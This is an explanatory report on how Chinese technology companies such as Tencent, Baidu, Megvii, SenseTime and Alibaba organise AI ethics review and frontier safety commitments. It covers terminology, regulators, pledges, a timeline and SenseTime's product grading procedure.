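# AI ethics committees and safety commitments of Chinese technology companies

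## The companies, the official bodies and the terms

Chinese technology companies began publishing ethical principles for artificial intelligence in 2018, and a few set up ethics committees, internal bodies that review AI projects or policies on ethical grounds. From 2024 many companies also signed pledges on the safety of advanced AI. These pledges introduced frontier safety, which is work on severe risks from the most capable models, such as help with weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control. The government also required ethics review, first for science and technology in general (the 2023 Measures) and then for AI (the 2026 Measures). Since April 2026 organisations whose AI work may raise ethical risks have had to submit it to an ethics committee or an outside service centre.

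A large AI company in China therefore has to follow ethics rules and, if it signed safety commitments, keep those too. The people, procedures and reporting lines it uses to do this are its compliance function. A company can have one function for both, a separate function for each, or a working function for one and little more than a web page for the other. The choice matters because the two jobs can require different expertise. Checking training data for bias takes lawyers and data scientists, while finding out whether a model can help someone make a pathogen takes biologists. A company that sends both jobs to the same committee may be doing one of them badly.

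### Two groups of companies

The earlier group, prominent before large language models, consists of Tencent (the messaging app WeChat), Baidu (search), Alibaba (online retail and cloud computing), and the face-recognition firms Megvii and SenseTime. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a 2021 survey by the German China-research institute MERICS, singled out Baidu, Tencent and Megvii for their published principles. It also found that few companies had turned such principles into concrete procedures.

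The later group develops large models. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), DeepSeek, MiniMax, 01.AI and Moonshot are start-ups. Moonshot makes the Kimi models. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) described Kimi K3 as the largest open-source model in the world by number of parameters. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is older and far bigger, but its AI research team, Seed, dates only from 2023.

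The groups overlap. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent also build large models, and all three signed the industry's safety commitments of December 2024. They are probably the most useful cases because, unlike a start-up that had no ethics committee in 2019, they have an ethics record going back some years to compare with their safety pledge.

### Anquan and keji lunli

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety (no accidental harm) and security (protection from attack or threat), so the reader has to work out the sense from the context. Sheehan (2024) pointed out in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that in AI policy the word covers everything from catastrophic risks to the cybersecurity of models and the control of politically sensitive content. Some translators write "safety/security" where they cannot tell which is meant.

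The Chinese word *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security", and official English versions use both. TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, published the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) in English, and both "cybersecurity" in the committee's name and "safety" in the document's title stand for *anquan*. The word also appears twice in the title of a draft national standard, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. CSET renders it once as "cybersecurity" and once as "safety". Neither term gives much idea of what the standard covers. According to CSET, its main aim is to stop AI systems from producing material that the Communist Party finds objectionable, from pornography and hate speech to criticism of the Party's monopoly on power.

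Translating *anquan* as "security" can also hide a frontier concern. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of a Chinese think tank's white paper has "AI Security" in its title, yet the passage on "security implications" opens with Asimov's laws of robotics and the public worries of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, which most English readers would call safety issues. In November 2026, 20 organisations launched a convention on AI agents (software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself). ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) summarised its *anquan* clause as "security defenses" against system vulnerabilities and malicious exploits. But the fuller Chinese account by 崔 (2026), *热点回应丨智能体安全互联有了自律公约*, also lists the risks of agents exceeding their authority and behaving uncontrollably.

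Context sometimes shows what *anquan* means. In July 2024 the Party leadership called for oversight systems to ensure AI *anquan*. Sheehan noted that the clause stood in a passage on public security, after food and drug safety and biological risks, while AI-generated content came up in a separate section. He concluded that the leadership had large-scale threats to the public in mind, but did not identify which ones. The *anquan* evaluations in China's first AI regulations, by contrast, were intended mostly to keep politically sensitive or rights-infringing content from spreading. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) urged caution for this reason, and treated the companies' December 2024 pledge on AI *anquan* as a case of "imagined convergence" with foreign worries about existential risk. That may go too far for some signatories, but a department with *anquan* in its name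 could be staffed by content moderators, network engineers or people who test models for dangerous capabilities, so the name alone is not evidence of frontier safety work.

*Keji lunli* (科技伦理) means "science and technology ethics". *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026) uses the official English translation, "sci-tech ethics". The term covers the ethics of research and development in every field, including AI and the life sciences, so a company's AI ethics review belongs to the same official system as a hospital's review of medical research. Reviewers examine an "activity", such as a research or development project.

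Ethics review in China covers more than "ethics" suggests in English. Under the 2026 Measures, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, a project is in scope if it carries risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. "Public order" is partly political. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* describes the purpose of review, in the earlier draft, as confirming that a technology neither endangers lives nor undermines the Party-led social order. Reviewers must also ask whether a system is controllable, which a Western AI laboratory would call a safety question. However, they test only whether a model copes with extreme situations and whether users can steer it and step in, not whether a very capable model might evade its developers. The terms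 "ethics" and "safety" therefore overlap, and a company could honestly describe the same work as either.

### Who does what

Under the 2026 Measures, the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) coordinates the supervision of science and technology ethics as a whole, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) leads on AI ethics together with other departments. MOST worked on AI ethics first. Its expert committee on AI governance drafted national principles in 2019 and a set of ethical norms in 2021, which included keeping AI under human control.

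The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, controls market access for many AI products. Companies register algorithms and generative AI services with it, a procedure known as filing. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) ranks the CAC as the most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. TC260, the standards committee, works under the CAC. Some high-risk projects may skip the government's expert ethics re-examination if ethical compliance is already a condition of their filing or approval.

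Three further bodies appear constantly in the record, and none of them is a regulator.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a research institute under MIIT. It also tests models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes CAICT's invitation to companies to register for a new round of assessments.

The AI Industry Alliance (AIIA) is an association of companies, universities and institutes. CAICT led its launch in October 2017 and runs its secretariat. New America's *Translation* (2019) of an early AIIA pledge called the alliance "pseudo-official" and counted more than 250 ordinary members and 29 vice-chairs. Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei were all vice-chairs, so they helped to run the association whose safety commitments they signed five years later.

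The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that it was a looser network of existing institutions, including CAICT, centred at Tsinghua University. At the time of their study, it mainly represented China in international discussions and did not test models itself. Its leaders credibly claimed government support, but its exact relationship with the government was unclear. Its Chinese name (中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络), unlike the English one, puts development before *anquan* and describes the body as a research network.

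CAICT is thus a research arm of the ministry that leads on AI ethics, the secretariat for a safety pledge, a tester and a member of CnAISDA. If a company deals with CAICT on both ethics and safety, that does not show that it answers to one authority for both.

### Principles, committees, pledges and frameworks

Companies and journalists often confuse four things. One is a statement of principles, in which a company sets out its values. Tencent's 2018 principles, for example, are that AI should be available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable. The company writes the statement itself and promises nothing specific to anyone, so the statement is evidence of what the company wanted the public to hear.

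An ethics committee is a group of people who can question a project, ask for changes or refuse it. The cases it has handled are much better evidence that it does so than a published list of members. MERICS reported that one foreign expert listed as a member of Megvii's committee said he had never joined.

A signed pledge is a promise to outsiders, usually in words that all signatories share, and a signature shows that a company accepted those words on a certain date. In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul Commitments). Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted. The AIIA text of December 2024 is the domestic equivalent. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists safety teams,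 model testing, data protection, infrastructure security, transparency and safety research among its subjects.

A safety framework is a document in which a company publishes which severe risks it tests for, the threshold at which it acts, and how it responds. It is the most demanding of the four to write, because outsiders can later compare the thresholds with test results.

A document's title does not reliably show what type of document it is. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* is guidance from a standards committee, and the 2025 Commitments Framework is a revised version of the AIIA pledge, so neither is a safety framework in the sense above. The AIIA's 2019 "joint pledge" reads mostly like a statement of principles.

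### Four marks of a single function

If a company handled ethics and frontier safety as one compliance function, both would have the same people in charge, the same project review procedure and the same list of risks, and the company would answer to the same outside authority for both.

| Mark | What points to one function | What points to two |
|---|---|---|
| People in charge | One executive or committee has responsibility for ethics review and for severe risks | Different heads, with separate lines to top management |
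| Review procedure | One review covers both, and one decision can stop a project or a release | An ethics committee approves the project; a safety team tests the model and decides separately |
| List of risks | Bias, privacy, weapons and loss of control appear in one working list | The ethics list and the safety list come from different documents and hardly overlap |
| Outside authority | The company reports on both to the same ministry or agency | Ethics reports go to the ethics authorities; safety reports go elsewhere |

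Some of the marks matter more than others. A shared list of risks takes little effort, since a company can copy one from an official document in an afternoon. Shared people and a shared procedure cost money and change decisions, so a company that has both runs one function in practice, even if it keeps two lists. The outside authority depends partly on how the state has divided the work, so a company may report to two agencies only because it is required to.

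One side may also barely exist as a function within a company. This may be so if the company has made public promises in that field but names nobody in charge, describes no procedure and reports to no one. Missing information doesn't prove it, because companies need not publish their internal arrangements, but it is stronger evidence if the company had promised to disclose them or describes its work on the other side at length.

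### Timeline

- **2018:** Tencent issued its AI principles.
- **31 May 2019:** AIIA released its draft joint pledge on self-discipline in the AI industry.
- **June 2019:** MOST's expert committee published national governance principles for AI.
- **September 2021:** The same committee issued the Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence.
- **2022:** The central authorities issued the Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics.
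- **2023:** The government issued the 2023 Measures on ethics review.
- **May 2024:** Sixteen companies, Zhipu among them, signed the Seoul Commitments, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported.
- **9 September 2024:** TC260 released version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework.
- **December 2024:** Seventeen Chinese companies signed the 2024 AIIA Commitments.
- **February 2025:** CnAISDA held its launch alongside the Paris AI Action Summit.
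- **July 2025:** The 2025 Commitments Framework came out in Shanghai.
- **7 August 2025:** MIIT and other departments opened the draft AI ethics measures for comment, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology adopted trial measures for ethical review*.
- **September 2025:** TC260 released version 2.0 of its framework.
- **3 April 2026:** MIIT announced the 2026 Measures, a joint text of ten departments, as Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reported.
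- **May 2026:** MIIT began a pilot programme for ethics review and services, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).
- **July 2026:** Baidu and other companies joined a pact on personal data and AI agents, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026).
- **August 2026:** ByteDance formed a top-level department for AI data and safety, according to TechNode's *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department* (2026).
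- **September 2026:** Version 3.0 of TC260's framework appeared in the newsletter briefs of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.
- **October 2026:** ByteDance's Seed team planned a department for model alignment and preparedness, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks*.
- **4 November 2026:** CAICT, Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and other founders released the self-discipline convention on AI agents at Wuzhen.

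## Published principles and "tech for good" programmes at Tencent and Baidu

The oldest evidence on the companies' ethics work is their own writing about it. Tencent and Baidu both published AI principles, and Tencent tied its principles to a much larger programme, "tech for good" (科技向善, *keji xiangshan*). These texts help show when an idea appeared and which ideas the companies grouped together.

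### How "tech for good" became Tencent's mission

The phrase "tech for good" seems to have started at Tencent Research Institute, the company's think tank. In March 2019 Pony Ma, Tencent's chairman and chief executive, put it in the title of a proposal to the national legislature, next to the official term *keji lunli*. On 6 May Ma told a conference that he hoped tech for good would become Tencent's vision and mission, as 环球网's *马化腾再谈“科技向善”* (2019) reported. Pandaily's *Tencent’s Pony Ma Declares Company’s New Mission And Vision Statement* treated a WeChat post by Ma as the official declaration. The formal change came on 11 November, when Tencent's *Value for Users, Tech for Good* (2019) introduced those words as "our new mission and vision".

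Tencent has given conflicting dates for its "tech for good" mission. Its *腾讯发布新蓝图* (2021) traces the mission to the company's reorganisation of 30 September 2018. But Tencent was still calling the mission new in November 2019, and according to Pandaily the mission that Ma announced in the second half of 2018 was to "bring quality life with digital innovation". November 2019 is therefore the safer date. Tencent (2019), a social responsibility report covering 2018, is also titled *Tech for Good*, which can make the slogan look a year older than it was.

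In the November announcement, Tencent listed the work it counted as tech for good. The toughest measure concerned children and games. Tencent had been introducing parental controls and a "healthy gameplay" system since 2017, and in 2019 it put the system into all its games and said it would shut down any that failed to adopt it. The list also included an AI tool that helped to search for abducted and lost children, a medical imaging product for doctors (Tencent Miying) and an annual charity appeal. Much of this work was older than the slogan, and the Tencent Foundation dates from 2007, so Tencent was mostly giving existing work a common name.

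Seng Yee Lau, a Tencent senior vice-president, told the Financial Times that tech for good rested on the idea that goodness comes from within the individual and not from government enforcement, according to WARC. But several Tencent products introduced a "youth mode" from 2019 under the guidance of the authorities, according to 环球网's *腾讯发布2021年PCG内容向善报告*, an article on a Tencent report that presented the modes as part of the company's mission. At least one of the clearest product changes was therefore partly a response to regulators.

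The large money came in April 2021. Tencent set aside an initial 50 billion yuan, or US$7.66 billion by the conversion in Shine's *Tencent’s big social welfare bid*, for what it called "sustainable social value innovation". Tencent listed eight fields:

- basic science
- education
- rural revitalisation
- carbon neutrality
- food, energy and water
- public emergencies
- technology for older people
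- digital tools for charities

These do not include AI ethics or AI safety. The announcement mentions AI mainly as a field in which Tencent was recruiting leading scientists.

Tencent's "tech for good" programme is also organised as a well-funded philanthropic arm, not an ethics function. Tencent merged its charity platform and corporate social responsibility department into a new division under a vice-president who had previously run Tencent News. The division would incubate projects in internal laboratories, without the usual commercial targets, and spin them off when they were ready. Nothing in Tencent's description gives the division the power to review or stop AI projects elsewhere in the company.

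### Tencent's "ethical ark"

Tencent's AI principles are a separate and much shorter text. Ma proposed its four words: available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable. Jason Si, the dean of Tencent Research Institute, translated them into English and wrote the explanation. He named the set ARCC, pronounced "ark", and compared it to Noah's ark. The institute's page has no date, but MERICS dates the principles to 2018. In 2021, MERICS judged them the most detailed that any Chinese company had produced.

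"Available" means that as many people as possible can benefit from AI and that algorithms treat them fairly. Si listed ways to deal with bias, including audits, impact assessments and an "ethical board". "Reliable" covers testing, privacy and protection from cyberattack, as well as "digital security, physical security, and political security". "Comprehensible" means that people get an explanation of decisions that affect them and can challenge those decisions, although Si did not ask companies to open up their technology completely. "Controllable" means that humans have effective control, the benefits substantially outweigh the risks, and there are limits on where AI may be used.

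One sentence under the same heading covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human ability in all areas, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), which far exceeds it. Under it, developers should ensure, as a precaution, that any such system "serves the interests of humanity".

All of this came under ethics, and safety was one of the things ethics was meant to deliver. In Tencent slides hosted by LF AI, an open-source software foundation, the principles appear under "tech ethics for AI", and the ark is for the "healthy and safe development of AI".

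Tencent has since reversed the order, and now publishes five *Responsible AI Principles* under "AI safety and governance". Fairness is one item in a list of risks, beside privacy, data security and misuse, and the word "ethics" does not appear. The four ARCC words and the sentence about AGI are also gone. In their place, Tencent describes a mechanism for finding and handling risks during development, deployment and operation, with "safety red lines" that it does not specify.

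The new page comes closer than the old one to describing a working procedure. It also lists ethical and safety risks together, which is weak evidence that a single function handles both. It omits the one sentence in which Tencent had anticipated systems more capable than people.

### Baidu: four principles and a privacy row

On 26 March 2018 Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, told a forum in Beijing that Chinese consumers would often let companies use some of their personal data in return for convenience. Pandaily's *Baidu CEO* (2018) gives a fuller account, in which Li said this applied only where privacy was protected and called the security of user information the "lifeline" of internet companies. Social media users were furious despite these qualifications, and according to South China Morning Post's *China wants to make its own rules for AI ethics*, the reaction caught Li off guard.

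Li's four principles of AI ethics are usually dated to 2018 as well. Baidu (2023) repeated them in a press release on 5 June, and the wording here follows the reprint in MarTech Series, *Baidu’s 2022 ESG Report Highlights “Safe and Controllable” as Highest Principle*. The highest principle is that AI should be "safe and controllable". The other three are that AI should give people more equal access to technology, help them to learn and grow "instead of surpassing and replacing mankind", and bring them more freedom and possibilities. The four principles do not include privacy, which was the subject of the row.

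The date of the principles is uncertain. *Baidu* (2025), by the investment manager Federated Hermes, dates them to the company's environmental, social and governance (ESG) report for 2020. Perhaps Li first stated them in a speech and Baidu put them into a formal report two years later. The principles did not satisfy Federated Hermes, which had asked Baidu in 2019 to publish AI principles and was still asking for comprehensive ones after the company's results of November 2023.

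Baidu also joined the Partnership on AI, an American-led body of companies and non-profits that develops good practice for AI. The Partnership announced Baidu as its first Chinese member on 16 October 2018 (Partnership on AI, 2018). In the announcement, Baidu committed to ensuring "the safety and controllability of the technology" and applying "the highest ethical standards" to all its products. Its example of safety work was a report on self-driving cars. Ya-Qin Zhang, then Baidu's president, said that safety, fairness and transparency "should not be an afterthought". This announcement also covers ethics and safety together, and safety here means preventing car crashes.

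Baidu left the partnership in 2020, after less than two years as a member. According to IndiaAI, the partnership's director, Terah Lyons, said Baidu had cited a weaker financial outlook and hoped to return in 2021. IndiaAI also reported that outside experts connected the exit with rising tension between China and the United States. A membership fee is a small sum for a company of Baidu's size, so the stated reason may not be the whole reason. Federated Hermes still credits Baidu with reaffirming its "active participation" in the partnership in 2020, the year it left, which is a reason to be careful with accounts that rely on what a company tells its shareholders.

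Baidu first reported an ethics body in its results for the third quarter of 2023, announcing that it had set up a Technology Ethics Committee in October "to guide the practices of technology professionals" (Baidu, 2023). The one-line announcement does not name the committee's members or describe its powers or any cases. In August 2024 the company published its "Baidu AI Ethics Measures", which the investor Federated Hermes describes as covering oversight by the committee, staff training, industry standards and contact with stakeholders. Federated Hermes welcomed the measures but suggested that Baidu add "no-go" areas, meaning uses of AI too risky to accept.

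### The proposals and the joint pledge of 2019

In March 2019 Li and Ma both raised the subject at the "two sessions", the annual meetings of China's legislature and its main political advisory body. Li, a member of the advisory body, asked for government-led planning and research on AI ethics. Xinhua's *Baidu CEO wants ethics research in AI strengthened* (2019) reports that Li warned of leaks of personal data, said that the Chinese debate had only just started, and wanted leading companies to take more responsibility for putting principles into practice. The South China Morning Post remarked that the proposal surprised some people because it came from Li, a year after the privacy row.

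Ma's proposal was more specific. It had three parts, according to 环球网:

- **Ethics:** The state should draw up ethical codes for new technologies, and regulators should support self-regulation by industry, including ethics review, self-regulatory bodies and industry standards. China should also help to build a common international framework for AI ethics.
- **Law:** China should settle the basic rules on collecting, using and protecting data, set *anquan* standards for AI applications, and act against new kinds of crime involving data and AI.
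- **Education:** Schools, companies and the public should learn about the ethics of technology.

Ma thus assigned ethics review to industry and *anquan* standards to the law. These are nearly separate functions, although both appear in the same document under the heading of science and technology ethics.

The draft "joint pledge" that the AIIA released on 31 May 2019 linked ethics and safety more closely. In New America's translation, Article 5 says that AI systems must be "secure/safe and controllable" throughout their lifecycle, and that humans must be able to supervise them and take over promptly. Article 10 commits signatories to "implement ethical reviews". Article 11 treats safety as part of ethics, listing "security and controllability" with privacy, transparency and inclusiveness among the "ethical principles" that the industry should learn to measure.

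Danit Gal, a technology adviser to a United Nations panel, thought Article 10 was unique among the world's AI principles. In an essay for Nesta, a British innovation foundation, Gal argued that ethical reviews and industry supervision brought a much stronger element of enforcement, "in the event that this joint pledge materialises". The text was still a draft for comment, and it was unclear whether every AIIA member would sign a final version. The draft had no deadlines, reporting duty or penalty. Signatories were to "accept society's supervision", but the draft included no procedure for it.

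### Publicity or preparation?

Critics have good grounds for calling these principles and programmes publicity. In its 2018 social responsibility report, Tencent described the report as part of an effort to "further engage the international investment community". Baidu published its principles in ESG reports, which are also read largely by investors. MERICS found few concrete procedures behind such principles and noted that firms were reluctant to pay for slow and costly safeguards. It also pointed out that the government was often a major customer, so companies could make ethics pledges while selling face recognition and ethnic-minority analytics to the police.

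The principles are often defended as preparation for rules that companies could see coming, and some evidence supports this. The State Council, China's cabinet, had called for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI in its 2017 development plan, so Tencent and Baidu were adopting language that officials already used. The English text of the government's June 2019 principles repeats the phrase (Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2019). Ma asked for industry ethics review four years before the 2023 Measures required it. Baidu says it had helped prepare close to 100 standards on AI safety and ethics by early 2023, which would have given it early knowledge of what they would require.

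Baidu set up a committee in October 2023, years after Li's principles and in the same year as the 2023 Measures. That is later than one would expect if the principles had been meant to prepare the company for regulation. A few weeks later, the analyst Paul Triolo told Fortune (2023) that discussion of AI risk in China would be "very much a government-driven thing", and Baidu's timing fits that. The early texts look most like an attempt to take part in writing the rules and to be seen doing so. They offer little evidence of any system for complying with those rules.

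### Extreme risk in the early texts

Some of the early texts briefly mention extreme risk, but none specifies a test, a threshold or a responsible person for it.

| Text | Closest wording to extreme risk | Procedure offered |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent's ARCC principles | Future AGI or superintelligence should serve humanity | Audits, suggested for bias and for transparency; an "ethical board", suggested for bias only |
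| Baidu's four principles | AI should not surpass and replace mankind | None |
| Ma's 2019 proposal | None in the press account; nearest is crime using AI | Ethics review by industry; *anquan* standards in law |
| AIIA draft pledge | Humans must be able to take over, to avoid "loss of system control" | Ethical reviews, without details |
| Tencent's current principles | Misuse of technology; unnamed "red lines" | Risk identification from development to operation |

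The AIIA's phrase "loss of system control" probably means something more modest than the modern worry that a very capable model might escape its developers. It follows a requirement about human takeover, and in 2019 the obvious case was a driver taking the wheel of a self-driving car. Baidu's line about replacing mankind could equally refer to jobs. Tencent's sentence on AGI and superintelligence is the only one that clearly concerns systems nobody had built yet.

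None of these texts deals with AI helping people make weapons, which is understandable because the language models of 2018 and 2019 could not give such help. But interest in such risks was still low in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared, when Triolo told Fortune that existential risk had not been much of a priority in the Chinese AI community, which was busy finding business uses for the technology. Ma warned that AI could "inflict huge pain" in a preface quoted in Dao Insights' *Tencent chief warns of “huge pain” ahead as AI advances*, but he was writing about the process of radical change, which sounds more like social upheaval than a catastrophe.

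Published principles show little about how a company makes decisions. Tencent could have red lines that no project has ever crossed, or could have relaxed one to allow a project, and its principles page would read the same. Nor do Baidu's principles show how many products, if any, its committee has rejected.

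## Case records of the ethics committees at Megvii, SenseTime and Alibaba

Megvii set up an ethics committee in 2019, SenseTime in 2020 and Alibaba in 2022, all before Chinese law required such committees. SenseTime has published a detailed review procedure, but the milestones it presents with the procedure are awards, standards and product launches, and include no rejected products.

### Megvii

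Megvii published its "Core Principles of our AI Practice" in 2019. The MERICS survey *Lofty principles, conflicting interests* (Arcesati, 2021) puts them on a timeline with Baidu's and Tencent's principles. All three companies stressed technical robustness and safety, human oversight, data privacy and accountability. A Megvii executive sat on the MOST expert committee that drafted the national principles the same year, so the similarity between the company's language and the state's is unsurprising.

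Megvii applied to list its shares in Hong Kong in 2019. MERICS, citing that application, described an AI Ethics Committee that was supposed to investigate problems inside the company, hear from whistleblowers and advise the board. According to that description, the board rather than the committee would decide whether to stop a product. The whistleblowing procedure is the most promising part, because whistleblowers could report a project that its managers would rather not submit for review.

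It is doubtful whether the committee ever worked like this. A foreign expert listed as a member said he had never joined, and MERICS could not establish what the committee had changed, if anything. This was the situation in 2021, and it does not show whether the committee still operates in 2026.

Megvii could use the committee to support its Hong Kong share listing, since a face-recognition company had to explain to international investors what it would do about misuse of its products. But in October 2019, while the application was pending, the US Commerce Department put Megvii on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to the companies named on it. The Hong Kong listing never took place. Megvii applied to Shanghai's STAR market in 2021 and withdrew the application in 2024.

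### SenseTime's committee and its members

SenseTime founded its AI Ethics and Governance Committee in January 2020. In its 2022 governance report, *“平衡发展”的人工智能治理白皮书*, the company said it wanted to deal systematically with risks from data, algorithms and the way people apply them. It had been collecting cases of good and bad AI ethics from around the world since 2019. The US government had put SenseTime on the Entity List three months before the committee was founded, which may well have sped up its creation, though SenseTime does not connect the two.

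In 2022 SenseTime's ethics committee had four internal and two external members, with backgrounds in technology, engineering, law and ethics. They included Yang Fan, one of the company's founders, and Zhang Wang, a SenseTime vice-president, who chaired the committee. Zhang was still chair in December 2025, when the committee issued a brochure, *商汤科技AI伦理与治理* (2025).

The two outsiders, who made up a third of the committee, probably see few products. According to the brochure, the chair and members set the strategy, take major decisions and approve policies. A secretariat handles daily business, and working groups carry out the projects. An ordinary product could therefore go from proposal to launch without either outsider hearing of it.

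The ethics committee's reporting line is less clear. The organisation chart in SenseTime's *2025 Sustainability Report* includes a "Council Board of Directors", which could mean the company's board or a council within the committee. An indirect line to the board is clearer, because SenseTime treats AI ethics as part of its environmental, social and governance (ESG) work, which the board's corporate governance committee oversees.

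Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor and independent director, chairs that board committee, according to SenseTime's *Annual Report 2025*. Xue knows the subject well and, as MERICS noted, has served on MOST's AI governance committee. Xue is the director best placed to question the ethics committee, but also helped present its work to the public by serving with Zhang Wang on the editorial board of SenseTime's 2022 governance report.

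SenseTime's ethics code has changed over time. SenseTime's *AI 可持续发展白皮书暨智能产业生态联盟倡议书* (2020) is probably the document that its English reports call the Code of Ethics for AI Sustainable Development, since the company describes both as the text included in a United Nations guide to AI strategy. It had four groups of principles, covering ethics, public benefit, industry and trustworthiness. In 2021 SenseTime adopted "balanced development" as its general view of ethics, with three principles:

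- **Human-centred:** AI should respect human rights, privacy and cultural differences, and people should apply it without bias.
- **Controllable:** humans develop AI, control it and carry the responsibility for what it does.
- **Sustainable:** AI should support the sustainable development of society, the economy, culture and the environment.

In the 2025 brochure SenseTime dates these ideas to 2017. As with Tencent's mission, the company's later account gives the earlier date.

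### How SenseTime grades a product

Since 2022 SenseTime has graded each product from E0 to E4 based on how much it affects the safety of the final product, individual rights, market fairness, public safety and ecological security.

| Grade | Products | Review |
|---|---|---|
| E0, no risk | No machine learning or other AI function | None |
| E1, low risk | No significant effect on the five things | Mostly self-assessment |
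| E2, medium risk | Indirect or potentially important effect | Specialised assessment; some products followed up after launch |
| E3, high risk | Direct effect | Strict review throughout; all products followed up after launch |
| E4, prohibited | Against SenseTime's principles or the law | Redesign or termination |

When a business team proposes a product, it opens a ticket on SenseTime's security operations platform and fills in an ethics checklist about the design. The ethics team assigns a grade and sends back a second checklist for the development stage. A product graded E0 leaves the process at this point, and one graded E4 cannot go ahead in its proposed form.

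Before release, the business team answers the second checklist and the ethics team reviews the answers. If the product fails, the business team has to fix the problems and submit it again. After launch, the ethics team follows all E3 products and some E2 products, which it picks at random or because they need special attention. The business team then supplies documents or arranges contact with customers and users.

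SenseTime wrote in 2022 that it could reject a proposal, halt a project in development or withdraw a product on sale. It also appointed ethics contacts in the business units so that the ethics team would not have to rely only on formal submissions.

The procedure has two weak points. Most of the information comes from the team that wants to launch the product, and even an honest team can easily miss a use it did not intend. The follow-up also targets the wrong people for some products. SenseTime's *Sustainability Report 2024* describes regular visits to customers or consumers after launch to confirm that no ethical risk has arisen. This makes sense for a medical product, but when a city buys a camera system, the city is the customer, and the people the cameras film have the most reason to complain.

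### One product: the chess robot

The 2022 governance report has one product case, a robot that plays Chinese chess. SenseTime launched it on 9 August 2022 as its first consumer AI product for the home. It has a camera and a mechanical arm, sits on a desk and teaches children to play on a real board instead of a screen.

SenseTime could have used this case to show how its grading works, but it gave no grade, checklist answers or decision by the ethics team. Instead, it described the robot's 26 levels of difficulty, more than 100 endgame puzzles and approval by the Chinese chess authorities, and concluded that the robot put "human-centred" design into practice. The account reads like a product announcement, and the report came out only a month after the launch.

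The published definitions allow a guess at the robot's grade. It uses machine learning, so it cannot be E0. It moves an arm close to a child's hands and has a camera in the family home, which seems to affect product safety and individual rights directly and would make it E3. But a reviewer who thought the arm too weak to hurt anyone, and knew that the camera saw only the board, could reasonably choose E2 or even E1. The grade determines how strict the later review is, but SenseTime has not explained its judgement, even for a toy-like product with little political sensitivity.

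The committee's report for the following year, SenseTime's *日日新，思无邪* (2024), used the company's large-model system, SenseNova, as its governance case. SenseNova is a far more demanding subject than a chess robot. The robot business has since become one of several spun-off companies, each with its own chief executive, so it is unclear whether the group's ethics team still reviews the robots.

### SenseTime's committee in 2026

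SenseTime's committee has remained active after the period when an ethics committee was mainly useful for a share listing. The company revised its charter in 2024 and had an outside auditor examine the ethics system, including the review platform, standards and actual review projects. In January 2025 the committee passed a pilot certification run by MOST and the State Administration for Market Regulation. In its 2025 sustainability report, published in 2026, SenseTime still called the committee the "core decision-making body" of its AI ethics governance.

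The audit is the better evidence because the auditor examined review projects as well as rules. However, SenseTime did not name the auditor or disclose any findings, and said only that it would use the results to improve the process. The certificate shows that officials accepted the committee's management system, and it should be useful now that companies must set up an ethics committee or outsource the work, a requirement CSET described in the draft rules.

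SenseTime reports that it had contributed to 34 standards related to AI ethics by the end of 2024 and more than 80 by the end of 2025, a rise so steep that the company may have changed how it counts. The performance tables in its 2025 report cover wastewater, packaging, days lost to injury and anti-corruption training, but not how many products the ethics team reviewed, how many received each grade or how many it turned down.

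SenseTime's review procedure also offers some evidence that ethics and safety are one function. At the design stage, the company lists the ethics review alongside its security and personal-data assessments as parts of one process for managing product safety. Its ethics system also includes rules on large-model safety, which set limits on data and content. Ethics and ordinary product safety therefore share a procedure, which is one of the stronger signs of a single function.

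This arrangement does not cover frontier safety. SenseTime, like Megvii and Alibaba, signed the industry's safety commitments in December 2024. A year later, its ethics brochure still listed the risks as privacy, data quality, opaque algorithms, discrimination, misuse and job losses, along with newer concerns about false content and attacks on models. It did not list the risk of a model helping someone make a weapon or evading its developers' control. It mentioned the military as one of the specialised fields in which a large model must follow both general values and professional norms.

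### Alibaba and the ethnicity labels

Alibaba announced a technology ethics committee in 2022, with a group of outside advisers. Advisers have less say in decisions than outside members do, because a committee can ignore their advice. An announcement is also weak evidence of what a committee does afterwards, as Baidu's one-line notice of 2023 showed.

Alibaba's most serious known ethics case arose before the company had set up its ethics committee. MERICS reported that Alibaba had developed face-recognition software that could identify Uyghurs and other ethnic minorities in pictures and videos. When this became public in December 2020, Alibaba said it was dismayed and that its cloud division had developed the feature in a test environment. It also said that no customer had used the feature and that the company had removed ethnic labels from its products.

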